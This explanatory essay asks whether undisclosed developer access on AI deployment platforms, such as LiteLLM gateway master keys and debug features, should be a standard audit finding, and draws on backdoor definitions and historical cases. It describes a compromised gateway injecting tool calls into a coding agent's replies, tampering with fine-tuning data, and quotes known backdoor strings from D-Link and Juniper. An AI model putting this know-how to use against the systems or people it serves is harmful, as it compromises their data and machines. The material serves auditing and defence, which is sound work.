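# Hard-coded credentials and debug features in AI deployment platforms: should undisclosed developer access be a standard audit finding?

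## Developer access, AI deployment platforms and audit findings

Software often ships with *developer access paths*, which are ways in for the people who build and maintain it, such as a built-in account, a test endpoint or a debug mode. A path is *undisclosed* if nobody has told the party that runs or relies on the system about it. Security reviewers treat fixed passwords and leftover debug code in routers, industrial controllers and other conventional products as well-known classes of fault, with names and usual remedies. Companies now run language models behind a newer layer of software, the AI deployment platform, which routes requests to a model, stores the keys its use is billed to, and offers ways to retrain and manage it. The question is whether auditors should routinely look for undisclosed developer access on these platforms and report it in a consistent form.

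Suppose a regional insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant. The engineer who set it up copied an administrator key from a public online guide and has since moved on. An auditor later confirms that staff log in with two factors and that the engineer's account no longer works, and passes the system. But anyone who finds the key in the guide and can reach the server can read what staff type into the assistant. The auditor missed this because the checklist didn't cover the key, not because of carelessness.

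### Following one request

A claims handler pastes a customer's letter into an application and asks for a summary. The application adds instructions that the handler never sees (the system prompt), and perhaps some records from the policy database, then sends everything to an *AI gateway*. A gateway sits between a company's applications and its model providers and holds the providers' keys, so that the applications do not each need a copy. In 2026, several security teams examined one of these gateways, the open-source LiteLLM, in detail. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM puts more than 100 providers behind one interface and, by the cloud security firm Wiz's count, runs in about a third of cloud environments.

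Everything passes through the insurer's gateway in readable form. An administrator can read the letter and the summary, copy the provider keys, lift spending limits and send requests to a different model. Someone could abuse this access to run up a bill on another party's keys. Shriki argues that the exposure goes further, because LiteLLM also runs Python code that administrators submit and connects to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside data and software.

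An administrator can also tamper with replies. In *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security demonstrated that someone who controls a gateway can add tool calls (requests to run a program or fetch a file) to the replies that a coding agent such as Claude Code receives. According to The Hacker News (2026), a developer in the demonstration types "hello" and the attacker gets a command line on the developer's machine.

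The gateway sends the request to either a self-hosted deployment or a hosted service. In a *self-hosted deployment*, the insurer runs the model on its own *inference server*, software that loads a trained model and answers requests to it. The letter must be in plain text when the model processes it, so an administrator of that server can switch on logging and keep every prompt and reply. The same person can load a different model under the old name, and the claims handler would see only a slightly different summary. With a *hosted service*, the provider runs the model and the insurer reaches it over the internet. Those servers also have administrators, but the insurer cannot inspect the servers and has to rely on what the provider chooses to disclose.

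Two other interfaces connect to the model but are not on the request's path. A *fine-tuning endpoint* lets the insurer train a model further on its own data, such as a few thousand old letters with good summaries. An administrator there can read the training file, which holds far more personal data than one prompt, and can change the model's behaviour by changing the examples. The change is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a review of configuration files will not reveal it. A *developer console* is the web interface where staff manage keys, models, prompts and logs. Its administrator can edit the system prompt, browse stored conversations and issue new keys, which may keep working long after the account that created them is closed.

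### Four credential problems

A key like the insurer's can go wrong in four ways that are easy to run together.

A *hard-coded credential* is a password or key written into a product's code or shipped files. It is listed as *CWE-798* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The entry covers an inbound and an outbound variant. In the inbound variant, the product checks logins against a fixed value that is the same in every installation, and an administrator usually cannot change or disable it without patching the program. In the outbound variant, the product contains a fixed key for logging in to another service, which in an AI system could be a model provider.

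AI software has produced an inbound case by accident. According to *Submit #778265*, a user's report in the public vulnerability database VulDB, OpenUI from Weights & Biases was supposed to insert a variable's value into the master key of the gateway it starts. The master key is the single credential that gives administrator rights. A programmer left out one letter, so every copy used the placeholder text itself as the key. An earlier fix had corrected a similar mistake three lines above but missed this one.

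A *default credential* is also the same in every new installation, but the customer can change it. According to MITRE's *CWE-1392*, makers ship defaults to simplify manufacturing or setup. Makers can ban values that do not vary between installations or force a change at installation, and MITRE rates both remedies "high" for effectiveness. It rates leaving the administrator to change the value "moderate".

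An *example credential* is a sample value in a setup guide, which goes live if the reader copies the command unchanged. LiteLLM checks logins only if the operator has set a master key, and many who set one keep the value from the documentation, according to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*. The distinction between an example and a default can disappear, though. Wiz found that some installation methods ship with a well-known key already in place, as Expert Insights reports in *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. Whether the operator copied the key or never changed it, the gateway accepts a key anyone can look up.

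A *leaked secret* is a credential that was private and unique until somebody exposed it, for example by committing it to a public code repository or pasting it into a support ticket. The product itself may have no flaw, and the fix is to revoke the key, issue a new one and find out how the first one leaked. A hard-coded outbound key also becomes a leaked secret when the source code becomes public.

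A gateway with no key fits none of the four categories. An auditor would have to record it as missing authentication, even though an intruder gets the same access.

### Debug features, forgotten and deliberate

A *debug feature* is a function meant for development or testing that shows or changes the internal state of a system. MITRE notes in *CWE-489* that developers commonly add entry points for testing that they don't intend to ship. Some of these ship anyway. In MITRE's example, a login page skips the password check when the web address contains a debug parameter. The exposure ranges from a few details about the server's settings to full control of the server. The remedy is to remove debug code before deployment. The *CWE-489* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, links the weakness to a pattern of attack on test and debug interfaces unintentionally left on in production.

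Developers also keep some of these functions on purpose. LiteLLM's administrators can register MCP tools that the gateway then starts as programs on its own machine, so anyone who becomes an administrator can run code there. The Hacker News calls this a design trade-off rather than a bug, and the patches don't change it. The same feature also had a bug that let callers start programs through endpoints meant for previewing a tool, and attackers exploited it. Upgrading fixes the bug, but the insurer still has to decide who may be an administrator and monitor what they register. Whether a function like this counts as a "backdoor" depends largely on intent and on who knew about it.

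### What goes into a finding

An *audit finding* is a documented gap between what a rule requires and what the auditor observed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, breaks a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect in *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the government auditing standards. The cause can then serve as the basis for a recommendation. For the insurer's key the result might look like this:

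| Part | The insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Rule (criteria) | The security policy requires staff to replace every supplied or sample password before a system goes live. |
| Observed condition | On the day of the test, the gateway gave administrator rights to a request that carried the key from the setup guide. |
| Cause | The deployment checklist covers user accounts but not the master key. |
| Effect | Anyone who can reach the gateway can read claims and copy the provider keys. |
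| Recommendation | Replace the master key and the provider keys behind it, and add the step to the checklist. |

If the vendor had hard-coded the key, the condition and the effect would be almost the same, but the cause would lie with the vendor and a longer checklist would not help. This is the practical reason for distinguishing the four credential problems.

An auditor needs a rule to compare an observation against before reporting a gap. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors who find the existing criteria inadequate must settle suitable ones with the board or senior management, and they may draw on laws, industry frameworks and benchmarks. The sample controls in GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the federal manual for auditing information systems, line up with the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST, but GAO warns auditors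 that the manual's framework is not itself meant as criteria. So an auditor who finds an open debug endpoint at the insurer, where no policy mentions debug endpoints, may be unable to report a formal finding until somebody agrees on a rule, however alarming the endpoint is.

GAO also has auditors ask separately whether a control's design could achieve its aim, whether the control exists in practice, and whether it worked consistently over the period. The insurer might have a sensible rule about keys and a checklist that includes it, but have skipped the checklist on one of its four gateways.

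In a *penetration test*, testers try to break into a system with permission, usually against a deadline, and report what worked. If they never try the key from the setup guide, a clean result is no evidence that the key has been removed. Audits still draw on these tests. One audit for the GSA Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the agency that handles property and purchasing for the US government, covered ten information systems for fiscal year 2024 and assessed what managers had done about a selection of penetration test results.

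A *CVE* is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product, regardless of who runs the product. It often appears alongside two other labels. The *CVSS* score rates severity on a scale up to 10, and Obsidian Security scored its chain of three LiteLLM flaws at 9.9. *KEV* is the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

None of these describes the insurer. A fully patched gateway can still use the key from the guide, and an auditor who checks only for open CVEs will pass it. The Wiz research describes two flaws in LiteLLM. One, a faulty login check on the MCP endpoint, received a CVE and was added to KEV. The other made every user an administrator whenever the operator had set up no authentication. Shriki reports that LiteLLM's developers fixed both, but that the second never received a CVE.

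### What would make a finding standard

A "standard finding" here has a named category, a test that any auditor can repeat, a default severity and an expected remedy, all set before the audit begins.

Version 5.0 of CWE, released in October 2026, lists names for 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). These names describe faults in products rather than gaps at a particular company.

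Undisclosed developer access can be hard to test for. The Institute of Internal Auditors counts evidence as sufficient when a competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. An auditor can easily meet that standard for a default key by sending a harmless request with each published value and recording the response. A hard-coded inbound password typically belongs to an account that is invisible outside the code, and MITRE rates testing from the outside as only moderately effective at finding hard-coded credentials. If the service is hosted, the customer's auditor may have no way to test for them at all. The Institute's standards then leave auditors to determine whether the missing evidence is itself a finding.

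A default severity can only be a starting point. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) advises auditors to rate findings by well-defined criteria. A published key on an internet-facing gateway could start at "high" and be lowered if only two machines can reach the gateway. Debug features vary too much to share one default, since some may reveal only a version number while others may give an attacker control of the server.

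The right remedy depends on why the access exists. A forgotten test endpoint can be removed before deployment, and a default key can be subject to a forced change at installation, but neither remedy suits a function the maker intends to keep. The closest model for that case is MITRE's advice for products that cannot do without a hard-coded credential, which is to restrict who can reach the feature behind it, for example by enabling it only at the system console and not over the network.

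## When does an access path count as a backdoor?

Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices*, reports that when a researcher finds an undocumented way into a router, camera or similar device and calls it a backdoor, the maker often replies that it is a debugging tool somebody forgot to remove. He also complains that industry, academics and the press use the word "backdoor" loosely.

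The two sides may agree about the code, since a forgotten test account and a planted one can look identical. Two papers try to define the builder's intent and the owner's knowledge in terms an outsider can check.

### Four parts, and four versions of one system

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that undermines a system's expected security by giving access to functions or information that would otherwise require special rights. The user does not know about this construct, though its builder does.

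In one framework, every backdoor has four parts and would not work without all of them. The *input source* is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection, a keyboard or the system clock. The *trigger* is a true-or-false check on that input. The *payload* is what the program does next, and the *privileged state* is where the intruder ends up, such as in an administrator's session. The payload can be a single step that bypasses the real check, as in a login routine that accepts either the correct password or a fixed secret word. It can also run any command the intruder sends.

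These four parts show that a way in exists, but not who knew about it. To capture who knew, Thomas and Francillon describe the system as a *finite state machine*, a standard model made of states and rules for moving between them. They write it as θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states, i the starting state, F the set of final states and Σ the set of conditions that can cause a move. The function δ takes a state and a condition and gives the next state.

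A router's settings page makes a small example. Say it has two states, "locked" and "open", and two rules:

- δ(locked, correct password) = open
- δ(locked, wrong password) = locked

A backdoor could be one more rule, δ(locked, secret word) = open. The rest of the machine stays the same, so an owner who only types passwords will never notice it.

Thomas and Francillon then compare four versions of the machine. The *developer's version* is the system as its builder understands it, the *actual version* is the program that runs, and the *expected version* is what the user believes the system does. The *reverse-engineered version* is the understanding an analyst builds by taking the program apart, starting from the user's beliefs and correcting them. In the router example, the extra rule appears in the developer's and actual versions but not in the expected one.

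They sort suspicious constructs into three classes, mainly by how the program gets from trigger to payload. If that step is explicit, meaning it is written into the program as ordinary code, they call the construct an *intentional backdoor*. If the step works only because of a bug, and nothing suggests anyone wanted the bug, they call it an *accidental vulnerability*. A *deniable backdoor* also looks like a bug, but there are non-technical grounds for arguing somebody planted it. The table shows where each would appear, with ordinary administrator access for comparison.

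| Construct | Developer's version | Actual version | Expected version | Reverse-engineered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Present | Present | Absent | Present if the analyst finds it |
| Deniable backdoor | Unknown | Present | Absent | Present if the analyst finds it |
| Accidental vulnerability | Absent | Present | Absent | Present if the analyst finds it |
| Ordinary administrator access | Present | Present | Present | Present |

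Their example of a deniable backdoor is a research demonstration in which Andriesse and Bos modified the web server Nginx. A malformed web request leaves particular values in memory. A later function then reads two variables that the program never set, picks up the leftover values and jumps to hidden instructions. A reviewer who found the trigger would see a common programming mistake. The hidden instructions would be much harder to explain as an accident, if the reviewer also found them.

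Thomas and Francillon also applied the framework to eleven real backdoors in routers, cameras, video recorders and a storage drive. They found that all eleven had explicit steps, so none was deniable, and concluded that the implementers should be held accountable.

That result is weaker than it first looks because the eleven were not a random sample but cases researchers had already found and published. Thomas and Francillon themselves note that documented backdoors tend to be simple, with a trigger such as a fixed password. A well-disguised backdoor would probably be recorded as an ordinary bug, if it were recorded at all.

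The definitions also make the result more likely, because any explicit route counts as intentional. One of the eleven is a Western Digital drive that gave administrator rights to any browser whose cookie (a small piece of data the browser stores and sends back) identified the user as an administrator. Somebody wrote that code on purpose, but the programmer may not have realised that users can edit their own cookies. The OpenUI slip described earlier raises the same problem, because the check against the master key is explicit but the programmer meant to check against a different value. An explicit route is good evidence that someone meant to write a check, but weaker evidence that they meant to defeat the product's security.

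### Intent, consent and access

In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) focuses less on a program's structure than on what the maker told the owner. He counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets all three of his tests.

For *intent*, he asks whether the mechanism is designed to work against the purposes that the maker disclosed to the computer's owner. For *consent*, he asks whether it runs without the owner's agreement. He counts consent as missing if someone forced it on the owner, or if the owner cannot switch the mechanism off. For *access*, he asks whether the mechanism can be controlled by an "undisclosed actor", meaning anyone other than the owner, users the owner has authorised, and outside parties the maker has named.

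The tests are linked by what Zdziarski calls the *user contract*, the shared understanding of what a mechanism is for. The maker creates this contract through its disclosures and can revise it, for instance by publishing release notes before an update. If the maker silently changes the mechanism's purpose, it breaks the contract, and the owner's earlier consent no longer counts.

The access test narrows the definition considerably. Zdziarski applies it to Code Red, a computer worm that infected web servers. He describes the first strains as self-contained, with no way for an outsider to control an infected machine, so they fall outside his definition. The later Code Red II installed a way for a remote attacker to take control, so he counts it as containing a backdoor.

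Disclosure can change whether an access path counts as a backdoor. Zdziarski argues that if a maker plainly told its customers that a government agency could install software on their machines through the update service, this would no longer be a backdoor. He thinks it would be a surveillance tool, which is worse, but the customers would at least know what they were choosing.

Zdziarski is strict about where the disclosure has to come from. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which AT&T built into a secure telephone, gave government agencies a way to decrypt calls. The press had covered the chip widely, but the telephone's manual did not mention surveillance, so Zdziarski treats the capability as undisclosed and the telephone as backdoored.

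### Worked example: the D-Link router

In October 2013 the security researcher Craig Heffner published a flaw in the built-in software of several D-Link home routers. With every request, browsers send a line of text called the *user agent*, which normally names the browser and its version. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described the flaw in *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013). The routers' web server accepted any request with the user agent "xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide" without checking whether the sender had logged in, and the sender could then do anything an administrator could. CERT/CC listed eight affected D-Link models and three Planex models that were probably affected.

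This is one of Thomas and Francillon's eleven cases, and it splits easily into their four parts:

1. The input source is the network connection that carries the web request.
2. The trigger is a comparison between the request's user agent and the fixed string.
3. The payload is the jump past the login check when the two match. Nothing else happens.
4. The privileged state is the same administrator access that the owner gets with the password.

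In the owner's version of the system, the only route to the settings is through the password, but the actual router has a second. Heffner presumably began with the owner's version and added the second route when he found the string comparison in the code. That route must also have been in the developer's version, because the comparison is explicit and serves no other purpose. Read backwards, the string begins "edit by 04882 joel backdoor", so it is hard to argue that the route was an accident. Under Thomas and Francillon's framework, it is therefore an intentional backdoor.

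CERT/CC could not tell where in the supply chain someone had added the backdoor, and noted that another company, Alpha Networks, may have manufactured the routers for both brands. If Alpha's programmers wrote the shortcut and never mentioned it, D-Link may have known as little about it as its customers did. It would still count as a backdoor, because somebody implemented it deliberately. But the advice to "hold the implementer accountable" is hard for customers to follow if they can't tell which company implemented it.

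Zdziarski's intent test needs more care, because the fixed string may not have been meant for spying. Krebs on Security reported Heffner's guess that other programs inside the router needed to change its settings automatically, for example to keep its internet address record up to date. The web server could already make those changes, but it required a password that the owner could change. The fixed string would have let the programs in whatever the password was.

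The shortcut still seems to meet the test. A login page's disclosed purpose is to keep out people without the password, and the shortcut defeats that purpose by design. Zdziarski finds that a nearly identical case, a router with a built-in "golden key" password for maintenance, breaks the user contract even though maintenance is a respectable aim.

Consent is easier to judge, because the owner did not know about the string and could not disable it by changing the password. D-Link routers came with web configuration from the internet switched off, which limited who could reach the page. But the shortcut still worked for anyone on the local network, and CERT/CC saw some evidence that at least one internet provider had supplied vulnerable routers with remote management turned on.

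The access test concerns who can get in, and anyone who learned the string had an administrator's control. The router therefore meets all three tests, although on Heffner's account the developers intended the string for another program in the same box, and so may not have had any outside person in mind. D-Link released updates on 28 November, about seven weeks after Heffner's post.

### Printed passwords and hosted services

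Suppose instead that the router had shipped with the password "admin" and the manual said so on its first page. A stranger could get in just as easily. But the password would not be a backdoor under Thomas and Francillon's definition, because the owner's expected version of the router would include it. It would not be one under Zdziarski's definition either. The maker disclosed the password and the owner can change it, so it meets neither the intent nor the consent criterion.

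Auditors rightly report unchanged default passwords anyway. Neither paper discusses auditing, but this implies that auditors should report more than backdoors. The insurer's gateway key should be reported even though it is not a backdoor in either strict sense, since the vendor published it in a setup guide. An audit programme that looked only for such backdoors would pass the gateway.

Whether a printed password counts as disclosed depends on how plainly it is printed. Thomas and Francillon accept that different users will have different expectations of the same system. At the insurer, the engineer who followed the guide knew about the key, but the security team may never have opened the guide. Zdziarski's definition of the owner as whoever is entitled to control access to the machine helps a little. In a company that could still be several people, so an auditor would have to settle whose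 knowledge counts before calling a path undisclosed.

A second gap matters more for hosted services. Thomas and Francillon assume that an analyst looking for a backdoor has the program itself, can examine its code and can watch it run in a debugger. Under their formal condition for detection, the analyst's reconstructed machine must contain all the states and transitions of the trigger and the payload, a route from the ordinary program into the trigger, and another from the trigger into the payload. The analyst must also show that the construct belonged to the developer's version.

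The insurer could meet those assumptions for a gateway it hosts itself, at least if it paid someone to do the work, but not for a model that a provider runs. Thomas and Francillon don't say so, but it follows from their account that a customer of a hosted service cannot carry out backdoor detection at all.

Testing from outside is a poor substitute for reading the software. A tester who knew that the D-Link string had 30 characters, and that it used only lower-case letters, digits and underscores, would face 37³⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁴⁷. Heffner had the router's software and could read the string in it. An outside tester might try strings that have already leaked. A match would prove that a secret string exists, but failed attempts, however many, would be very weak evidence that none does.

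Owning a product doesn't guarantee access to its program. Thomas notes that analysts sometimes have to extract a device's software from the hardware, which takes specialised tools and considerably more expertise. He also excludes backdoors in machine-learning models from the framework. An analyst could therefore reconstruct every state of an inference server and still have nothing to report about behaviour someone trained into the model it loads.

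### Should intent matter to an auditor?

Some definitions of a backdoor don't require intent. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference for writers of internet standards, Shirey (2007) says a back door can be an unintentional flaw or a mechanism installed by the system's creator or an intruder. He adds that it need not be malicious, and gives the example of operating systems that ship with hidden accounts for service technicians.

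Recent usage is also unsettled. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that developers build, but it also refers to "unintentional backdoors" and gives forgotten debug access as an example. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) defines a backdoor in program code by its hidden functions and secret trigger.

The best reason to consider intent is that it affects how a company should respond. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 published flaws partly by how they got into the system. Thirty-two were accidental, ten were malicious, and eight were "intentional but non-malicious", a group that would include a remote debugging feature that can also be used to break in. They warn that the sample is not representative, so the proportions don't carry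 over to other software, but their reason for sorting flaws this way still applies. More code review and testing should reduce accidents, but if people are planting flaws, a company may do better to spend the money on vetting its programmers and on penetration testing.

An auditor could extend that reasoning. If someone at a vendor planted an access path, an update that removes the path doesn't remove that person, so the vendor's other products are worth checking too. That person also knew about the path from the start, so the customer should search old logs for signs of use. A vulnerability caused by a programmer's typo calls for less investigation, although an outsider may have found and used it.

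Evidence of intent is hard to get. Thomas and Francillon suggest checking a project's version history, which can show who added a suspicious line and when. Where only finished programs are available, an analyst can compare successive releases and ask whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. They concede that these methods rely on human intuition and don't prove intent. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also says that a good backdoor can look exactly like a normal programming mistake. Investigators then need other signs, such as a hijacked developer account.

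Even full public debate may not settle whether an access path is a backdoor. Apple's file relay service ran on millions of iPhones and iPads without their users' knowledge and provided a way to bypass backup encryption. Apple said the service was for diagnostics. Zdziarski, who had taken part in the dispute, argued that it lacked users' consent and was accessible to undisclosed actors, but he left the question of intent open. Apple might have meant to bypass the encryption for its engineers' convenience, or it might have designed a diagnostic tool badly. If Zdziarski couldn't decide using his own test, an auditor with a deadline and no access to the vendor's engineers is unlikely to do better.

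Auditors would also struggle to make a finding about intent meet their standard that someone else could repeat the work and agree. Two auditors can each send the D-Link string and confirm that the settings page opens, but they could easily disagree about what Joel intended.

An access path creates the same exposure whether a developer left it by accident or on purpose. Landwehr and colleagues observe that an accidental flaw can be just as dangerous as a malicious one once an intruder exploits it. If auditors gave accidents a lower severity, vendors would have one more reason to call an access path "leftover debug code", as many already do.

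So intent should probably affect the cause and follow-up work recorded in a finding, but not whether the auditor reports the path or how severely they rate it. Disclosure is a better test, because an auditor can compare what the product does with its manual, release notes and contract. That comparison still takes judgement when a warning is vague or deep in the documentation, but the auditor doesn't have to infer intent. For the D-Link router, the auditor would record that a request with a fixed string opened the settings page, that no document supplied to the owner mentioned the string, and that the owner could not disable this access. They would record the cause as an undocumented check in the supplied software, with its origin and purpose unknown.

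## How default passwords and debug code became a recognised finding

An auditor who found the D-Link string could file it under a weakness MITRE had already named and described, but auditors in the 1980s had no such catalogue. Whether a machine kept a built-in password or an active test command depended largely on what the vendor had left in and how careful the local administrator was. A few public break-ins and an effort from about 2006 to classify such faults changed that.

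### The sendmail DEBUG command

On the evening of 2 November 1988, somebody released the Morris worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that this one spread to thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days.

One of its ways in was sendmail, the program that handled mail on most UNIX systems derived from Berkeley's version. Other machines connected to sendmail to deliver messages, and normally had to name a user as the recipient. If the sending machine first issued the command DEBUG, sendmail accepted a set of commands in place of the recipient. Testers used this to check that mail was arriving at a site without having to run the routines that work out addresses.

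*Sendmail Debug Mode*, an account of the attack hosted at MIT, explains how the worm used the feature:

1. The worm connected to sendmail and switched on debug mode, which lasted for that connection.
2. As the recipient, it gave a command that stripped the headers off the message and passed the rest to a command interpreter.
3. The body of the message was a script that created a short program, the "grappling hook".
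4. The grappling hook copied the rest of the worm from the machine that had sent the message, and the new copy began to run.

The worm didn't need a password for any of this.

Berkeley had known that debug mode was on by default. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, several people had reported it during the release of 4.2BSD, but the next version, 4.3BSD, still had it on, and so did Sun's releases. The makers of Ultrix, another UNIX system, left it on in a test version but switched it off before shipping. Several customers, including MIT's Project Athena, also knew and went out of their way to disable it. Disabling it was probably much harder for sites that had received only the compiled program.

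Sendmail was so complicated to configure that people often used its debug option, and Spafford says this is why many vendors and administrators left it in. The MIT account also includes a rumour that sendmail's author had added the feature to get around security on a machine he was using for testing. DEBUG was therefore hardly a secret, but Spafford says most administrators knew little about how sendmail worked, so many of them may not have known that a stranger could use it.

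The worm filled machines with copies of itself until some stopped working. Spafford found no sign that it damaged files or sent out information from the systems it infected. Many sites added to the disruption by cutting off their mail to stop the worm, and the shutdown of major mail relays delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours. DEBUG was only one of the ways the worm spread. It also exploited a bug in another program, guessed passwords and abused trust relationships between machines.

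Berkeley had a preliminary patch for sendmail within twelve hours of the worm's discovery and shipped the next version with DEBUG switched off. Spafford suggested that administrators who still wanted the feature could put it behind the machine's administrator password. He warned against compiling a fixed password into the program, because many sites might then share the same password and seldom change it. MITRE now gives much the same reason in its entry on hard-coded credentials. If every installation has the same password, anyone who learns it can attack all of them, and a worm can do so automatically.

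### Sorting the faults into classes

Other vendors did ship fixed passwords. Borland's Interbase database accepted the username "politically" with the password "correct". The program added this account to its user list every time it started, so the account would presumably have returned if an administrator deleted it. Because Interbase let users define their own functions, anyone with the account could take control of the server. The account went unnoticed for seven years and was discovered in 2001, shortly after the source code became public.

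Wysopal and Eng, who both worked for the security company Veracode, collected this case and more than a dozen others in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007), written for a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They sorted the cases by how the access worked, so that a reviewer would know what to look for in a program's code.

| Class | Example | What a reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
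| Special credentials | The Interbase account | Fixed text that the program compares with a user's input or passes to a password function |
| Hidden functionality | A tampered copy of the publishing software WordPress, which ran commands sent in an extra web parameter | Parameters that the server reads but that appear on none of its forms |
| Unintended network activity | A tampered release of the network monitor tcpdump, which contacted an outside machine and hid that traffic from the user | Connections to an address or port that is fixed in the code |
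| Manipulation of security-critical parameters | An attempted change to the Linux kernel that would have given ordinary programs administrator rights | Code that sets a value where it would normally compare two values |

The Linux case depended on a single missing character. One line appeared to check whether the current user's number was zero, the administrator's number. Because the line had one equals sign instead of two, it set the number to zero. The maintainers removed the line before any user received it.

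Wysopal and Eng classify leftover debug code as hidden functionality, giving the WIZ command in early versions of sendmail as an example. The category therefore includes both forgotten test commands and deliberately planted ones. This makes sense for a reviewer, who has to search for both in the same way and can ask about motive afterwards.

Wysopal and Eng recommend *static analysis*, which means examining a program's code without running it. They argue that testers who only run a program will miss most backdoors because they don't know the secret input. But a fixed password has to be somewhere in the code. A tool can list all the fixed text in a program, then narrow it to text that the program compares with something. It can also look for scrambled passwords, which have predictable lengths. MD5, a common scrambling method, produces 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters.

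A search for fixed passwords would probably miss the undocumented password in Intel's NetStructure 7110, a device for handling encrypted web traffic, because each device computed its own from its network hardware address. Wysopal and Eng also concede that no tool can determine what a programmer intended, and they expect so many false alarms that a person will have to check the results.

They say that backdoors turn up especially often in appliances, and that manufacturers often build them in for customer support, such as helping customers who have lost the password. They accept that this works but still count it as a risk, and an auditor could reasonably do the same.

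Their claim that backdoors in open-source software tend to surface quickly, while those in compiled programs can last for years, needs more caution. The WordPress backdoor lasted less than a week and the Interbase one lasted seven years. But an outsider had altered WordPress on a download server, so its developers had a clean copy to compare it with. The Interbase account had been in the product for years, and there may have been no clean copy. That difference could explain much of the gap.

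MITRE's catalogue gave reviewers names to cite for these flaws. Its entry for active debug code, CWE-489, dates from July 2006, and MITRE credits it to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a classification of software security errors by Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw. The entry applies to any product released with debugging code still active, whatever the reason, so it would have covered Sendmail in 1988.

A product can contain both debug code that should have been removed (CWE-489) and a hard-coded credential (CWE-798). One of MITRE's examples for CWE-798 is a program that enters "Diagnostic Mode" for anyone who types the built-in password "Mew!". An auditor could report the mode, the password or both. The vendor would fix both problems by removing the diagnostic mode, but only replacing the built-in password with one the customer chooses would leave the debug code in place.

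MITRE also classes hard-coded credentials as a form of "Lack of Administrator Control over Security", which sets them apart from the default credentials in CWE-1392. A customer who learns about a hard-coded password usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

### The Siemens database password

Plant operators use Siemens's WinCC software to monitor and control industrial equipment, including in the water, food and chemical industries. In 2010, the software stored its data in a database with a built-in administrator password. Users could neither change nor disable the password, according to *Siemens SIMATIC WinCC Insecure SQL Server Authentication* (2012), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

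In July 2010, researchers reported that a worm, Stuxnet, was using a password hard-coded into a SCADA system, a type of software for supervising industrial equipment. Zetter (2010), in *SCADA System's Hard-Coded Password Circulated Online for Years*, reports that the password had been on product forums in Germany and Russia since at least 2008.

The password let an attacker read and change files and settings on the target system. Stuxnet also exploited other flaws, so it is hard to say how much of the worm's effect depended on the password.

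Graham Cluley's *Yes, there’s malware. But don’t change your SCADA password, advises Siemens* reports that a Siemens spokesman told journalists the company would not advise customers to change default settings, including the password, because this could affect plant operations. An administrator could apparently change the password in the database, but WinCC would keep trying the old one and stop working properly. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Zetter that if the system worked this way, Siemens had been negligent.

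An auditor who reported the password to a water company in July 2010 would have been right, but the company could have done little except limit which machines could reach the database and wait for Siemens. ICS-CERT later recommended a similar restriction as an extra precaution.

That year, Siemens released a fix that removed the built-in credentials and had the database check users through Windows instead. ICS-CERT filed the flaw under CWE-798, although the advisory's heading calls it "use of default credentials". An auditor who relied on the heading might have told the customer to change the password, which Siemens had warned against.

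Hard-coded credentials kept appearing after the fix. CISA's 2013 advisory *Siemens WinCC 7.2 Multiple Vulnerabilities* lists another one in the same product line. MITRE also cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten vendors. More than one of those vendors used hard-coded credentials.

In *ICS Alert 10 301 01*, issued later in 2010, ICS-CERT also advised asset owners to audit their control systems for default passwords and common vendor accounts, whether or not the systems were connected to the internet. Some control systems that were reachable from the internet still had these defaults for remote access, and attackers could look many of them up in manuals and online lists.

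This was only advice, but an owner who followed it would now look for default passwords on every control system instead of waiting for an advisory about a particular product.

### The Juniper password

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015), an internal code review found two problems. One let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections between sites, and the other let a stranger log in as an administrator.

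Juniper didn't publish the password, but its repair made the password easy to find. The company reissued older versions of ScreenOS with the unauthorised code removed and very little else changed. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) describes comparing one of the faulty versions with its repaired twin. In one of the functions that handled logins, the faulty version compared the user's input with a piece of fixed text, and the repaired version did not. The text was the password:

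`<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`

The password looks like a template for a debug message, in which the program would replace each percent sign and the letter after it with a name or number. ScreenOS contained many such templates, and whoever chose the password presumably wanted it to be mistaken for one. Anyone who entered it with any username got the highest privileges on the device.

An employee of the security company Fox-IT said the company had found the password within six hours. A quick search by Rapid7 found about 26,000 NetScreen devices with a remote login service open to the internet. Not all of them would have been vulnerable, since the password worked in only four releases of ScreenOS.

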